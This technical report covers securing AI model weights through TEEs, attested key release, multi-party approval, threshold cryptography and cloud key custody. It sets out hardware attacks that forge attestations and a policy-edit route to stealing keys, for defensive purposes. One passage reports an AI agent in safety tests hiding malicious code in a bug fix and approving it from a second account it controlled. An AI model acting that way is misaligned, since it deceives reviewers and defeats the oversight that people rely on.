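| The firmware is recent enough | An intruder reinstalls old firmware with a known flaw |
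| The attestation contains the current challenge | An intruder replays a recorded attestation |
| The KMS encrypts the DEKs to p | A proxy or load balancer reads them on the way |
| This program may use this KEK | A TEE approved for one model requests the keys to another |

An attacker gains little just by replaying an old attestation, because the KMS would encrypt the DEKs to the old public key, and the matching private key is kept inside the TEE. Replay becomes dangerous if the attacker has since obtained that private key, perhaps through a flaw in the old firmware. The challenge guards against this by requiring the machine to prove its current state.

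The firmware check works only if someone raises the minimum version after every security fix. If the developer raises it before updating the nodes, running replicas keep running, but any that crash can't reload. Updating the nodes in batches first is safer, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

Old versions of the developer's program are just as dangerous. An attacker can start a retired version with a known bug on genuine, fully updated hardware, get the keys released to it, and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The developer prevents it by deleting a version's measurements from the approved list on the day it retires that version.

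A KMS that validates signatures incorrectly could accept a malicious program. An auditor can test for this by sending attestations with one fault each, such as an altered byte, an old challenge or debugging switched on, and checking that the KMS refuses them all.

### Why the program needs an audit and a reproducible build

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If the approved program contains a function that sends the weights over the network, the hardware will still attest to it correctly and the KMS will release the keys. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the program uses the weights only for inference.

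Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that works with many models, because it rarely needs changing and each audit stays valid for longer. But the TEE also contains an operating system kernel and libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The two companies advise starting from an empty software image and adding only what the program needs. Even then, the code is too long to read line by line, so auditors should concentrate on the parts that handle keys, network connections and incoming data.

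An intruder on the build server can insert code after the source has been reviewed, so reading the source isn't enough. A reproducible build turns the same source into exactly the same bytes every time. Two teams can then build the program on separate machines, and the developer approves the measurements only if they match. Every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to assembling the container image and packaging it for the TEE, because a single differing timestamp in the result changes the hash.

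If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source. This provides weaker evidence than a reproducible build because they have to judge which differences are harmless.

### Extending the TEE to an accelerator

A TEE on the processor doesn't automatically include the GPU, which is a separate device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to include it, which can be grouped into three designs.

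| Design | Where the weights are in plaintext | What the KMS has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator obtains the DEKs itself | The accelerator | The accelerator |
| Two TEEs exchange data through an encrypted buffer | The processor's TEE and the accelerator | Both |
| The processor's TEE takes over an ordinary accelerator | The processor's TEE, the bus and the accelerator | The processor's TEE, and the barriers around the accelerator |

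In the first design, the processor only forwards ciphertext, so its software doesn't need a TEE. This design protects the weights best but requires the most from the accelerator.

NVIDIA's GPUs use the second design. The processor's TEE decrypts each chunk with its DEK, encrypts it again under a session key shared with the GPU, and puts it in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the chunk and decrypts it.

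The third design suits accelerators without their own security features. Either the hardware reserves the accelerator for one TEE, or the developer treats a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and all its services, as the TEE. The weights cross the bus unencrypted, so an attacker who probed the bus could read them.

When the processor and the GPU each have a TEE, the processor's TEE has to verify the GPU before sending it anything. In *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of AI models, the virtual machine obtains a token from an H100 that covers the GPU's boot code, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode. The KMS can check this token itself or rely on the approved program to have checked it.

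### What current hardware encrypts and attests

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE.

| Hardware | Its own memory | Its connections | What it attests to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon with TDX | Encrypted | PCIe only together with a suitable GPU | The software loaded at launch |
| AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Encrypted | PCIe only together with a suitable GPU | The software loaded at launch |
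| NVIDIA H100 | In plaintext, behind access controls | PCIe data and commands | Boot code, firmware and mode |
| NVIDIA B200 | Best treated as plaintext | PCIe data, commands and NVLink | The GPU's configuration, alongside the processor's attestation |

The sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested an H100, notes that GPUs don't encrypt the memory they compute with. Asad and Grunseid describe weights on a B200 as encrypted even in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what confidential mode encrypts includes only PCIe copies, commands and NVLink traffic. An auditor should therefore assume that the weights are in plaintext in GPU memory and that the GPU protects them only by blocking the server from reading them. This works against a root user. The main obstacle for someone with laboratory equipment is that the memory chips are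 in the same package as the GPU, which makes them much harder to tap than a server's removable memory modules.

Cloud providers already rent out H100s with either AMD or Intel processors. The Azure machine in *Confidential LLM Inference* had an AMD processor, and according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud offers H100s with Intel TDX.

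Comparable public tests are hard to find for AMD's and Intel's accelerators, or for chips that cloud providers design, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. AMD's and Intel's TEEs protect their CPUs but don't necessarily protect their accelerators. A developer who uses any of these chips should assume the third design applies until the supplier documents something better.

### What confidential mode costs

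Most of the figures below come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran paired speed tests on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They assumed that the security worked.

| Workload | Test set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | B200, Intel TDX | Under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, SGLang as shipped, sending commands one by one | B200, Intel TDX | 35 to 39% |
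| Inference on one GPU, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | H100 on Azure, AMD processor, vLLM | Under 10% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | B200, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200, 41 to 43 billion parameters, 16-bit format | 10 to 13% |

**Loading.** The encrypted path carries 10 GB per second, so each GPU's 125 GB takes 12.5 seconds to load instead of two. Adding threads doesn't help because only one processor core at a time encrypts for each GPU, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second. If all eight GPUs load in parallel, the node can take in 80 GB per second, more than the 50 GB per second its network connection delivers. Confidential mode therefore shouldn't delay a fleet start much, but reloading from main memory after a program crashes will take noticeably longer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to start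 the virtual machine or complete the attestation.

During inference on one GPU, confidential mode barely affects the GPU's arithmetic, but each command from the CPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Generating one token can require hundreds of commands. In a small test program with 181 commands per step, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The 12 extra microseconds per command, which Asad and Grunseid treat as a minimum, account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added. Recording all the commands in advance and submitting them together as a CUDA graph reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

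A developer who simply switches on confidential mode could therefore lose a third of the throughput and wrongly blame the hardware. The cause is hard to find because confidential mode disables NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools, which could leak protected data. Engineers have to do most of the tuning with confidential mode off.

**Inference on several GPUs.** Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows inference further. To make up for a 3 percent loss in throughput, the developer would need about 207 replicas of the example model instead of 200. This estimate is probably too low, because each replica spans two servers and these tests did not measure confidential traffic between servers.

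**Training** costs more because it depends more heavily on that traffic.

Asad and Grunseid's employer benefits from low figures for performance loss, but *Confidential LLM Inference* also found a low loss on the H100, and that loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Performance is no longer a good reason to avoid TEEs when serving models.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory modules. A fourth attack, published in 2026, needs no device.

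| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | About $50 | Secrets from TEE memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD TEE |
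| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | None | The seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic memory encryption. The processor uses AES-XTS or a closely related mode, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore see when a value recurs, which can be enough to work out a key that a program uses in a predictable way.

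Intel's older TEEs for personal computers had a better design that varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB. For servers, Intel raised the limit to 1 TB and gave up that variation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel considers it impossible to repair the encryption engine with a microcode update, so existing servers will stay vulnerable.

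Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestations for any software on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It adds that one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest level of trust.

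The attack also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing without breaking into a GPU. The researchers presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without any TEE.

The manufacturers don't treat these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to the forum post, Intel assigned the problem no CVE number, the usual identifier for a security flaw, and AMD plans no firmware updates.

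This position is defensible if the data centre's operator is trustworthy, because the operator can keep strangers away from the servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres resist these attacks better. But many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, whose technicians open servers every day. A developer who rents machines should count on a TEE to stop the operator's remote administrators, but not to stop a technician working for a state.

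*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root seed from AMD's Milan processors using software alone, so guards can't stop the attack. AMD derives each attestation key from this seed and the firmware version. Someone with the seed can therefore compute the key for the newest version while the machine runs old, vulnerable firmware, which defeats the KMS's firmware check. A KMS that protects valuable weights should refuse all attestations from Milan processors.

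### What a stolen attestation key can unlock

With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign an attestation that contains the approved measurements, the current challenge and the attacker's own public key. Every signature is valid, so the KMS unwraps the DEKs and encrypts them to that public key. An attacker who also has a copy of the ciphertext can then decrypt the whole 2 TB model without breaking into a GPU or a serving node. Requiring a GPU attestation as well adds little protection, because the attacker can get one from a genuine GPU elsewhere.

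Chuang and colleagues did not steal model weights this way, but the forged attestations they produced are exactly what a KMS relies on.

The danger is greatest if the KMS accepts any genuine processor, because an attacker could then buy a server and extract its attestation key without going near the developer's data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the hardware is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. The example fleet of 3,200 GPUs has 400 servers with two processors each, so a complete list would have only 800 entries. With that list in place, the attacker would have to extract a key from one of those 400 servers.

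The developer can limit the damage from such a theft with four further rules:

- The KMS accepts requests only over the cluster's own network, and only with a credential from the node's TPM as well as the attestation.
- Each node can obtain only the DEKs for its half of the model.
- A request from a node that isn't due to restart raises an alarm and gets no keys.
- The KMS stays offline except when replicas need to load.

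Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest the last rule for particularly risky models. It conflicts with fast recovery from crashes, so a large public service would probably need spare replicas to follow it. The developer also has to decide who runs the KMS, since an operator who can bypass its policy can get the keys without forging an attestation.

### The SL5 draft's requirements for accelerators

Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, accelerators should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Current products fall short in several ways.

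| Requirement | Gap in current products |
|---|---|
| The accelerator decides which of its memory the server can read | NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE for this |
| The accelerator runs only signed code, down to individual operations | Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE here too |
| No sequence of approved operations can leak the weights | Current implementations have no mechanism for this |
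| Tamper protection covers the computing cores and memory | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks |

TEE.fail shows that relying on the processor leaves a serious gap. The attack exploited the processor's removable memory, and forged processor attestations were enough to get around the GPU's protection. An accelerator with its own identity key, built in at manufacture, could authenticate directly to the KMS and receive the DEKs without involving the processor. The draft requires such a key and secure storage that the server can't read.

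The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of weights within the accelerator and another sends a block of results to the server. Both are harmless in normal use, but a compromised server could run one after the other and receive weights instead of results. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this, because each operation is genuine.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor. The other is for the developer to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it complicates the software and would especially restrict researchers who change their code every day.

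The draft also tells buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They should confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestations verify correctly, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. Manufacturers can't add missing features to a chip after finalising its design, so developers have to put these requirements into contracts years in advance. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for the task force's target date.

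## Requiring several people to approve a key release

A KMS that checks attestations follows a policy, and somebody has to be able to edit it. If one administrator can do so alone, an intruder who takes over that account can read the example model's weights without touching the HSM:

1. The intruder copies the 2 TB of ciphertext and the 40 kB of wrapped DEKs from storage.
2. The intruder adds a line to the KMS policy that lets the stolen account unwrap DEKs under the serving KEK, and deletes the line that demands an attestation.
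3. The intruder sends 1,000 unwrap requests. At a quota of 1,000 per second, this takes one second.
4. The intruder restores the old policy and decrypts the weights elsewhere.

The KEK never leaves the HSM, which works as designed. The KMS log records the change, but an alarm five minutes later is too late because the developer can't take back the DEKs.

The intruder can make this attack harder to notice by adding a malicious program's measurements to the approved list, which looks like an ordinary software release. If the policy lets a group such as "evaluation staff" unwrap keys, whoever runs the company's user directory can also join that group without editing the policy. A second person therefore has to approve changes to the policy, the list and the group's membership.

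### Approval workflows in software

In an approval workflow, software blocks a request until another person approves it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends a version in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time.

An approval workflow can cover almost any action, including changes to a cloud provider's policies. But the workflow software needs permission to make those changes, so an intruder who controls its server can make them without approval. An administrator who can still log into the KMS directly can do the same. An auditor should try to change a test policy from every administrator's account, including the one that owns the cloud subscription.

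The software also counts accounts rather than people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog commentary, describes an attack by an AI agent during tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The agent submitted a real bug fix with malicious code hidden in it to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A key release workflow that asks for two logins would be open to the same attack. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key makes this much harder for an agent or a remote intruder.

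### Quorums inside an HSM

Many HSMs can require M of N custodians to approve a protected command. Each custodian has a smartcard with a private key, and the HSM stores the matching public keys. When someone requests a protected command, the HSM issues a random challenge. M custodians sign the command together with the challenge, and the HSM carries out the command only after checking M signatures from different cards. A compromised server between the custodians and the HSM can block the command but can't forge an approval.

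A custodian's laptop can still display a harmless command while the card signs a different one, so custodians should compare a hash of the command on a separate device before signing.

An HSM processes only its own commands, such as exporting a key or adding a user, and editing a KMS policy isn't one of them. The KMS can usually log in to the HSM and unwrap DEKs at any time, so requiring a quorum for the HSM's administrative commands wouldn't stop the attack above. To prevent it, the KMS must reject any policy that M custodians haven't signed, and no single administrator should be able to replace the code that checks the signatures. Some HSMs can run a customer's own code internally, which makes them a good place for this check.

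### Splitting the key with Shamir's scheme

The developer can also divide the key so that no custodian has all of it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

Suppose the key is 19 and any two of three custodians should be able to restore it. All calculations are modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31. The developer picks a random slope, here 8, and computes three points on the line

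f(x) = 19 + 8x (mod 31)

The shares are f(1) = 27, f(2) = 35 − 31 = 4 and f(3) = 43 − 31 = 12. If custodians 1 and 3 meet, they calculate the slope as (12 − 27) / 2 = −15 / 2. Since −15 equals 16 modulo 31, the slope is 8, and the key is f(0) = 27 − 8 = 19.

Custodian 1 knows only that the key plus the slope equals 27. Each possible key from 0 to 30 fits exactly one slope, so the share reveals nothing about the key. For a quorum of M, the developer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree M − 1. A real 256-bit key needs much larger numbers, but the method is the same.

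The machine that combines the shares ends up with the whole key. Malware on that machine can steal it, and anyone who sees the key no longer needs the other custodians. Shamir's scheme is therefore best for rarely used backups, such as the root key's smartcards, and an HSM should combine the shares.

### Threshold cryptography

With threshold cryptography, the custodians use their shares without ever combining them into the key. In an example with the same three shares, the KEK is now the private half of a key pair.

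The calculations with wrapped DEKs are modulo 311. In this system the powers of 18 repeat after 31 steps, which is why the shares modulo 31 work as exponents. Suppose a wrapped DEK comes with the public number 18, and opening it requires 18¹⁹ mod 311 = 7. The machine that wrapped the DEK could calculate the 7 from the public key and a random number of its own, without knowing the 19. To unwrap the DEK:

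- Custodian 1 computes 18²⁷ mod 311 = 265.
- Custodian 3 computes 18¹² mod 311 = 89.
- The machine that wants the DEK computes 265¹⁷ × 89¹⁵ mod 311 = 140 × 140 mod 311 = 7.

The exponents 17 and 15 are public and depend only on which custodians take part. They work because 17 × 27 + 15 × 12 = 639, which is 19 modulo 31. The requesting machine obtains 7, which decrypts one DEK, but no machine computes 19. With numbers of realistic size, today's computers could not feasibly work back from a value like 265 to a share like 27.

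In this example, whoever calculated the shares had to know the 19. Distributed key generation avoids this by having the custodians create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists anywhere.

The custodians can be servers instead of people, so this is the only one of the four mechanisms that directly protects automatic loads. Three servers could each hold a share and check every request against their own copy of the policy. An intruder who edits one copy gets only one partial result, which is useless on its own. Each server must have a different administrator, because someone who can edit all three policies can defeat the scheme.

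AES has no comparable mathematical structure, so splitting an AES key this way requires secure multi-party computation. This is much slower than the method in the example, though it might be acceptable for a few thousand 32-byte DEKs. However, a large quantum computer could break the method in the example, as it could other public-key encryption of the same generation.

Standards for threshold cryptography are at an early stage. In March 2025 NIST published the second draft of a call for threshold schemes for signatures, public-key decryption, AES and other operations. Under the call, researchers submit designs for public analysis, which may later lead to recommendations. A developer who needs FIPS validation should therefore ask a supplier whether the certificate covers the threshold protocol or only the ordinary cryptography underneath it.

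| Mechanism | What enforces the approval | Where the whole key exists | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval workflow | Software in front of the KMS | In the HSM | People's access to weights, policy changes |
| HSM quorum | The HSM's firmware | In the HSM | Key exports, root key use, signed policies |
| Shamir's scheme | Mathematics, until the custodians combine their shares | On the machine that combines them | Backups |
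| Threshold cryptography | Mathematics | Nowhere, if the custodians generate it jointly | Automatic releases by several independent servers |

### Deciding what needs approval

The KMS should handle key requests for model loads automatically, and people should approve changes to the rules it follows, because they can't approve every load. If two people each spent one minute on every node when the example fleet starts, the 400 nodes would take 800 minutes of their combined time, or more than 13 hours, for a load that could finish in 20 seconds. At the same rate, ByteDance's 190 resharding jobs a day would add more than six hours a day.

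| Action | Suggested approval |
|---|---|
| An approved program on a listed node loads weights | None beyond the automatic checks |
| An employee gets access to plaintext weights | One colleague, for a few hours |
| A change to the KMS policy or the groups it names | Two people from different teams, after a 24-hour wait |
| A new program for the TEE | Two people, at least one of whom has rebuilt it from source |
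| Export of a KEK or of unencrypted weights | Three of five custodians |
| Use of the root key | Three of five custodians in one room |
| A change to the approvers, their required number or the logs | At least as strict as the strictest action affected |

Without the last rule, an intruder could lower the quorum from three to one and then approve everything alone. A new TEE program needs the rebuild because the approvers otherwise see only a hash, and they can't tell from a hash whether the program is malicious.

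### Collusion and missing custodians

A larger quorum makes theft harder but raises the chance that too few custodians are available to approve a release. Suppose each custodian has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal or having a compromised smartcard, and is unreachable 10 percent of the time. If these risks are independent, the options compare as follows.

| Quorum | Chance that attackers control enough custodians | Chance that too few are reachable |
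|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 8.1% |

Requiring approval from three of five custodians is sensible for rare actions, and two of five for actions that can't wait long. The custodians' independence matters more than the exact numbers. If one IT administrator can take over all five custodians' laptops and reset their cards, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker controls that administrator, that risk alone is 0.1 percent, about 100 times the 0.001 percent in the table.

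Custodians should therefore work in different teams and, if possible, different cities, and use devices that no single administrator controls. A chief executive who can dismiss all five custodians may not need to compromise any of them to get a key released, so at least one should report to someone else, such as the board. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation works best for everyday requests, because requesters can't predict who will approve them. Rotating the custodians of key shares is riskier, because former custodians may keep copies of shares that still work.

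### Emergencies

An outage at night puts pressure on the developer to let one person bypass the quorum. NIST's advice on dual authorization also warns about situations that demand an immediate response for public or environmental safety. The developer can avoid most such conflicts by requiring several people to grant access but letting one person block a node or a program immediately. A mistaken block interrupts the service but leaks nothing. Deleting a key also cuts off access, but it should require a quorum and a waiting period because it could destroy the model.

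Any emergency account the developer keeps should be able to restore an earlier, approved policy but not write a new one. An account with unlimited rights would recreate the single administrator account that the quorum was meant to eliminate. The restored policy must not bring back a retired program with a known flaw. Using the account should alert every custodian, and its access should expire within hours.

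### Coerced approvers and approval by habit

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists coercing employees among the physical attacks it considered. A quorum helps because the attacker has to threaten several custodians at once, and ideally they are in different places. The 24-hour wait gives the others time to notice. A duress PIN, which appears to work but silently raises an alarm, gives a threatened custodian a safer way to refuse. The developer should keep the custodians' names confidential.

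Approving out of habit is probably a more common problem. Someone who has approved 500 legitimate requests will hardly read the next one. The developer can reduce the number of requests by automating routine ones, and can show approvers exactly which lines of a policy would change, not just the requester's summary. The security team can also mix in harmless test requests that an attentive person would reject. If approvers accept 10 out of 50 tests, a single approver has roughly a 20 percent chance of accepting a malicious request that is just as easy to spot. Requiring two approvers would reduce this to 4 percent if they judged independently, but the second often assumes that the first has checked.

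AI assistance can weaken that independence further. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If both approvers rely on the same model's summary of a policy change, one error or successful manipulation can mislead them both, so at least one of them should read the change itself.

### What AI developers report about their own practice

Anthropic publishes the most detail, nearly all of it self-reported. In 2023 it said it was implementing two-party control, and its May 2025 report describes the system in operation. To access model weights, an employee has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically.

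Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) repeats that a second employee must approve access to weights, and extends this rule to "other sensitive resources". It adds that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. If the network rule covers changes to the KMS policy, it would hinder an intruder who tries the policy-edit attack from their own computer. Anthropic redacted part of its description of the approval system, citing public safety.

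The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security under "blocking interventions", alongside sandboxing and code review. According to ai.rud.is, the report names ten controls, including two-party approval, but redacts caveats on six of them without saying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the approval system has exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls in general.

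Anthropic also doesn't claim that its defences as a whole would stop the people whom two-party approval should restrain most. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard covers criminals, other non-state attackers and "basic" insiders, but not "sophisticated insiders", whom the February report defines as insiders who have permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anyone entitled to use the approval system is therefore outside the threat model. Two-party approval can still stop such a person acting alone, and it clearly helps against an outsider who has stolen one employee's account.

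This exclusion has drawn criticism. *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a LessWrong post by an outside critic, challenged Anthropic's compliance with its own policy. Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team replied that a policy update excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concerns. His reply answers the compliance question but not whether the standard is high enough. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, objects more broadly that Anthropic can change the 2026 version of the policy at any time, so outsiders ultimately have to trust the company.

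Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds general security certifications that require audits. But its 2025 report includes no auditor's finding on whether someone can bypass the approval system, the finding a customer or regulator would most need.

OpenAI described a similar system in a 2024 post about its research infrastructure. An internal service called AccessManager sends access requests to designated approvers. Access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one party and expires after a short time. OpenAI's description is also self-reported, and neither company's description shows whether one administrator can edit the policy that controls the decryption keys.

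Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. These levels are targets, so they don't show who has to approve access to the weights today. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the developers all commit in their policies to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves, but these commitments are too general to show whether a developer requires a quorum to release a key.

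### The SL5 draft's rule on dual authorization

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues adopts NIST's control AC-3(2), which requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. Each organisation chooses the actions, with an emphasis on operations involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must hold SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. Candidates for this level and their references are interviewed, and the organisation intensively monitors the work of those who receive the clearance.

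Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries. They leave open whether this vetting can be enough without government help. Dual authorization partly makes up for weak vetting, but a state with years to prepare could recruit two people, or recruit one and compromise the other's device.

The draft lets an organisation enforce the rule by either splitting cryptographic secrets or using an approval workflow. A workflow alone seems too weak against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop, because they could break into the workflow's server and approve their own request. An auditor should expect an HSM quorum or a split key for exports and root key use, and signatures from several custodians on every KMS policy. The draft's minimum is two people, so a developer could require three.

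## Dividing key custody between developer, cloud provider and serving partner

A developer that rents servers, or lets a partner serve its model, must decide which company has custody of the keys, meaning the power to use them, copy them or control who may use them. A quorum of the developer's staff can't control a KMS that another company runs. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the one that requires the most trust in the host, the company that owns the servers. In the table, "alone" means without the other company's cooperation.

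| Arrangement | Who can decrypt the stored weights alone | Who can comply with a legal order | If the key holder is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider | The provider | New loads stop until the provider's service recovers |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's KMS | The provider, by bypassing the developer's policy | The provider; the developer, through the KMS | The same |
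| Imported key | The provider; the developer, if it keeps its own wrapped DEKs | Either | The same, but the developer can use its copy of the key elsewhere |
| External key manager run by the developer | The developer, or neither company if both encrypt the DEKs | The developer, with the provider's help if both encrypt | New loads stop, running replicas continue |
| KMS inside the enclave | Neither, as far as the TEE's isolation holds | The developer, if it keeps an original | No outside link, but the key may disappear if the enclave stops |

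The table applies only to stored copies. A host that runs the model on ordinary servers can read the weights from memory under any of these arrangements, so an external key manager adds little protection against the host unless the model runs in a TEE.

### Keys in the provider's own systems

The cloud provider creates a provider-managed key, sets the rules for it and decrypts files for every account with read permission. Such a key is good enough for an outer layer of encryption around shards that the application has already encrypted, but not as the only protection.

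With a customer-managed key, the developer controls the access policy. AWS's *External key stores* describes the usual arrangement, in which Amazon generates and uses the key in its own HSMs and is responsible for keeping it secure and available, while the customer decides which accounts may use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this cloud-native KMS the most convenient of the three placements they compare. Some cloud KMSs can already recognise a TEE's attestation.

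Pattern Labs and Anthropic also give the main argument against this approach, which is that the policy can be changed or bypassed. An intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account can edit it. The provider can reach the KMS both over the network and in the data centre, so it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights. The two companies apply the same objection to any host other than the developer that is restrained only by a software policy. Such a host would still need the ciphertext, but a cloud provider that also stores the files already has it.

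To import a key, the developer generates it in its own HSM and uploads a copy to the provider's KMS. This lets the developer control how the key is made and keep a copy in case the provider loses its own. The developer must still trust the provider as much as before, because the provider can use the key as freely as one it made itself. The developer also has to make the key exportable, which weakens the rule that a KEK never leaves its HSM. Even with the same KEK, the developer may not be able to unwrap DEKs that the provider's KMS has wrapped in its own format, so the developer should also wrap each DEK in its own HSM.

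### An external key manager

An external key manager is an HSM or similar system that the developer runs outside the provider's cloud. AWS's version keeps Amazon's KMS in the middle. To wrap a DEK called D, the KMS encrypts it with an Amazon key, Kₐ, and sends the result to a proxy program that the developer runs. The proxy passes it to the developer's key manager, which encrypts it again with the developer's key, Kₑ:

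W = Encrypt(Kₑ, Encrypt(Kₐ, D))

To unwrap W, the developer's key manager removes the outer layer and Amazon's KMS removes the inner one. Neither company can decrypt W alone, and the developer can log or refuse each request.

However, Amazon's KMS still obtains D at the end of every unwrap. AWS lists only the ciphertext and the external key's ID as the contents of a decryption request, so the developer's key manager may receive no attestation and have to rely on Amazon's KMS to check it. If an attacker controlled that KMS, the key manager might be unable to tell the attacker's requests from legitimate ones.

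Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a setup that keeps the cloud provider out of the key exchange. The developer builds its own KMS on its own machine, either on its premises or at a different cloud provider, and the TEE gets its DEKs directly from this KMS through attested key release. Someone who takes over the developer's account at the host can't change the KMS's policy, but someone who takes over a KMS administrator's account might, so policy changes still need a quorum. The developer also has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys in a system it built itself, and validate attestations correctly. The two companies warn that the last two may be hard to engineer.

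AWS advises most customers against external key stores because the risk to availability and speed outweighs the perceived security benefit. The company adds on its security blog that a failed HSM on the customer's premises can stop critical services and that a lost key can mean lost data. Amazon sells the alternative, but the advice is reasonable for a database that needs keys all day.

Model weights are a better fit because a replica needs its keys only while loading. If each of the 200 example replicas crashes once a month on average, a ten-hour failure of the key manager would leave about three of them down. The same failure would be much more serious during a power cut or the release of a new version, when the whole fleet has to load.

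The link also limits how quickly a fleet can start. According to Futurex's *XKS architecture*, a guide from a manufacturer of key managers, AWS recommends that the proxy handle about 1,800 requests per second and answer within 250 milliseconds. If all 400 nodes unwrap 1,000 keys each, they need

400,000 / 1,800 ≈ 222 seconds,

compared with less than a second of the proxy's capacity if each node unwraps one key. AWS also recommends a network round trip of at most 35 milliseconds between the cloud region and the key manager. Light in an optical fibre can travel about 3,500 km and back in that time, so a key manager in London would miss the target for a data centre in Virginia.

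Double encryption makes it easier to lose data. If the developer loses its key or permanently withdraws it, nobody can recover the ciphertext. Deleting the KMS key on Amazon's side has the same effect, because the developer can't recreate it from the external key. The developer should therefore use this scheme only for serving copies and keep an original elsewhere under its own KEK.

### A KMS inside the enclave

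In the third placement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare, the KMS runs inside the same TEE as the model. The KMS generates the key there and never sends it out, so the TEE doesn't need an outside connection to fetch it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively mandating this placement.

The developer still has to build a secure KMS, and preserving its key is a particular problem. Some TEEs have neither permanent storage nor a confidential source of random numbers that gives the same values after a restart, so a KMS running in one can neither save its key nor regenerate it. An enclave that never shuts down can keep the key in its encrypted memory, but if the power fails, the key is lost and the ciphertext at that site becomes useless.

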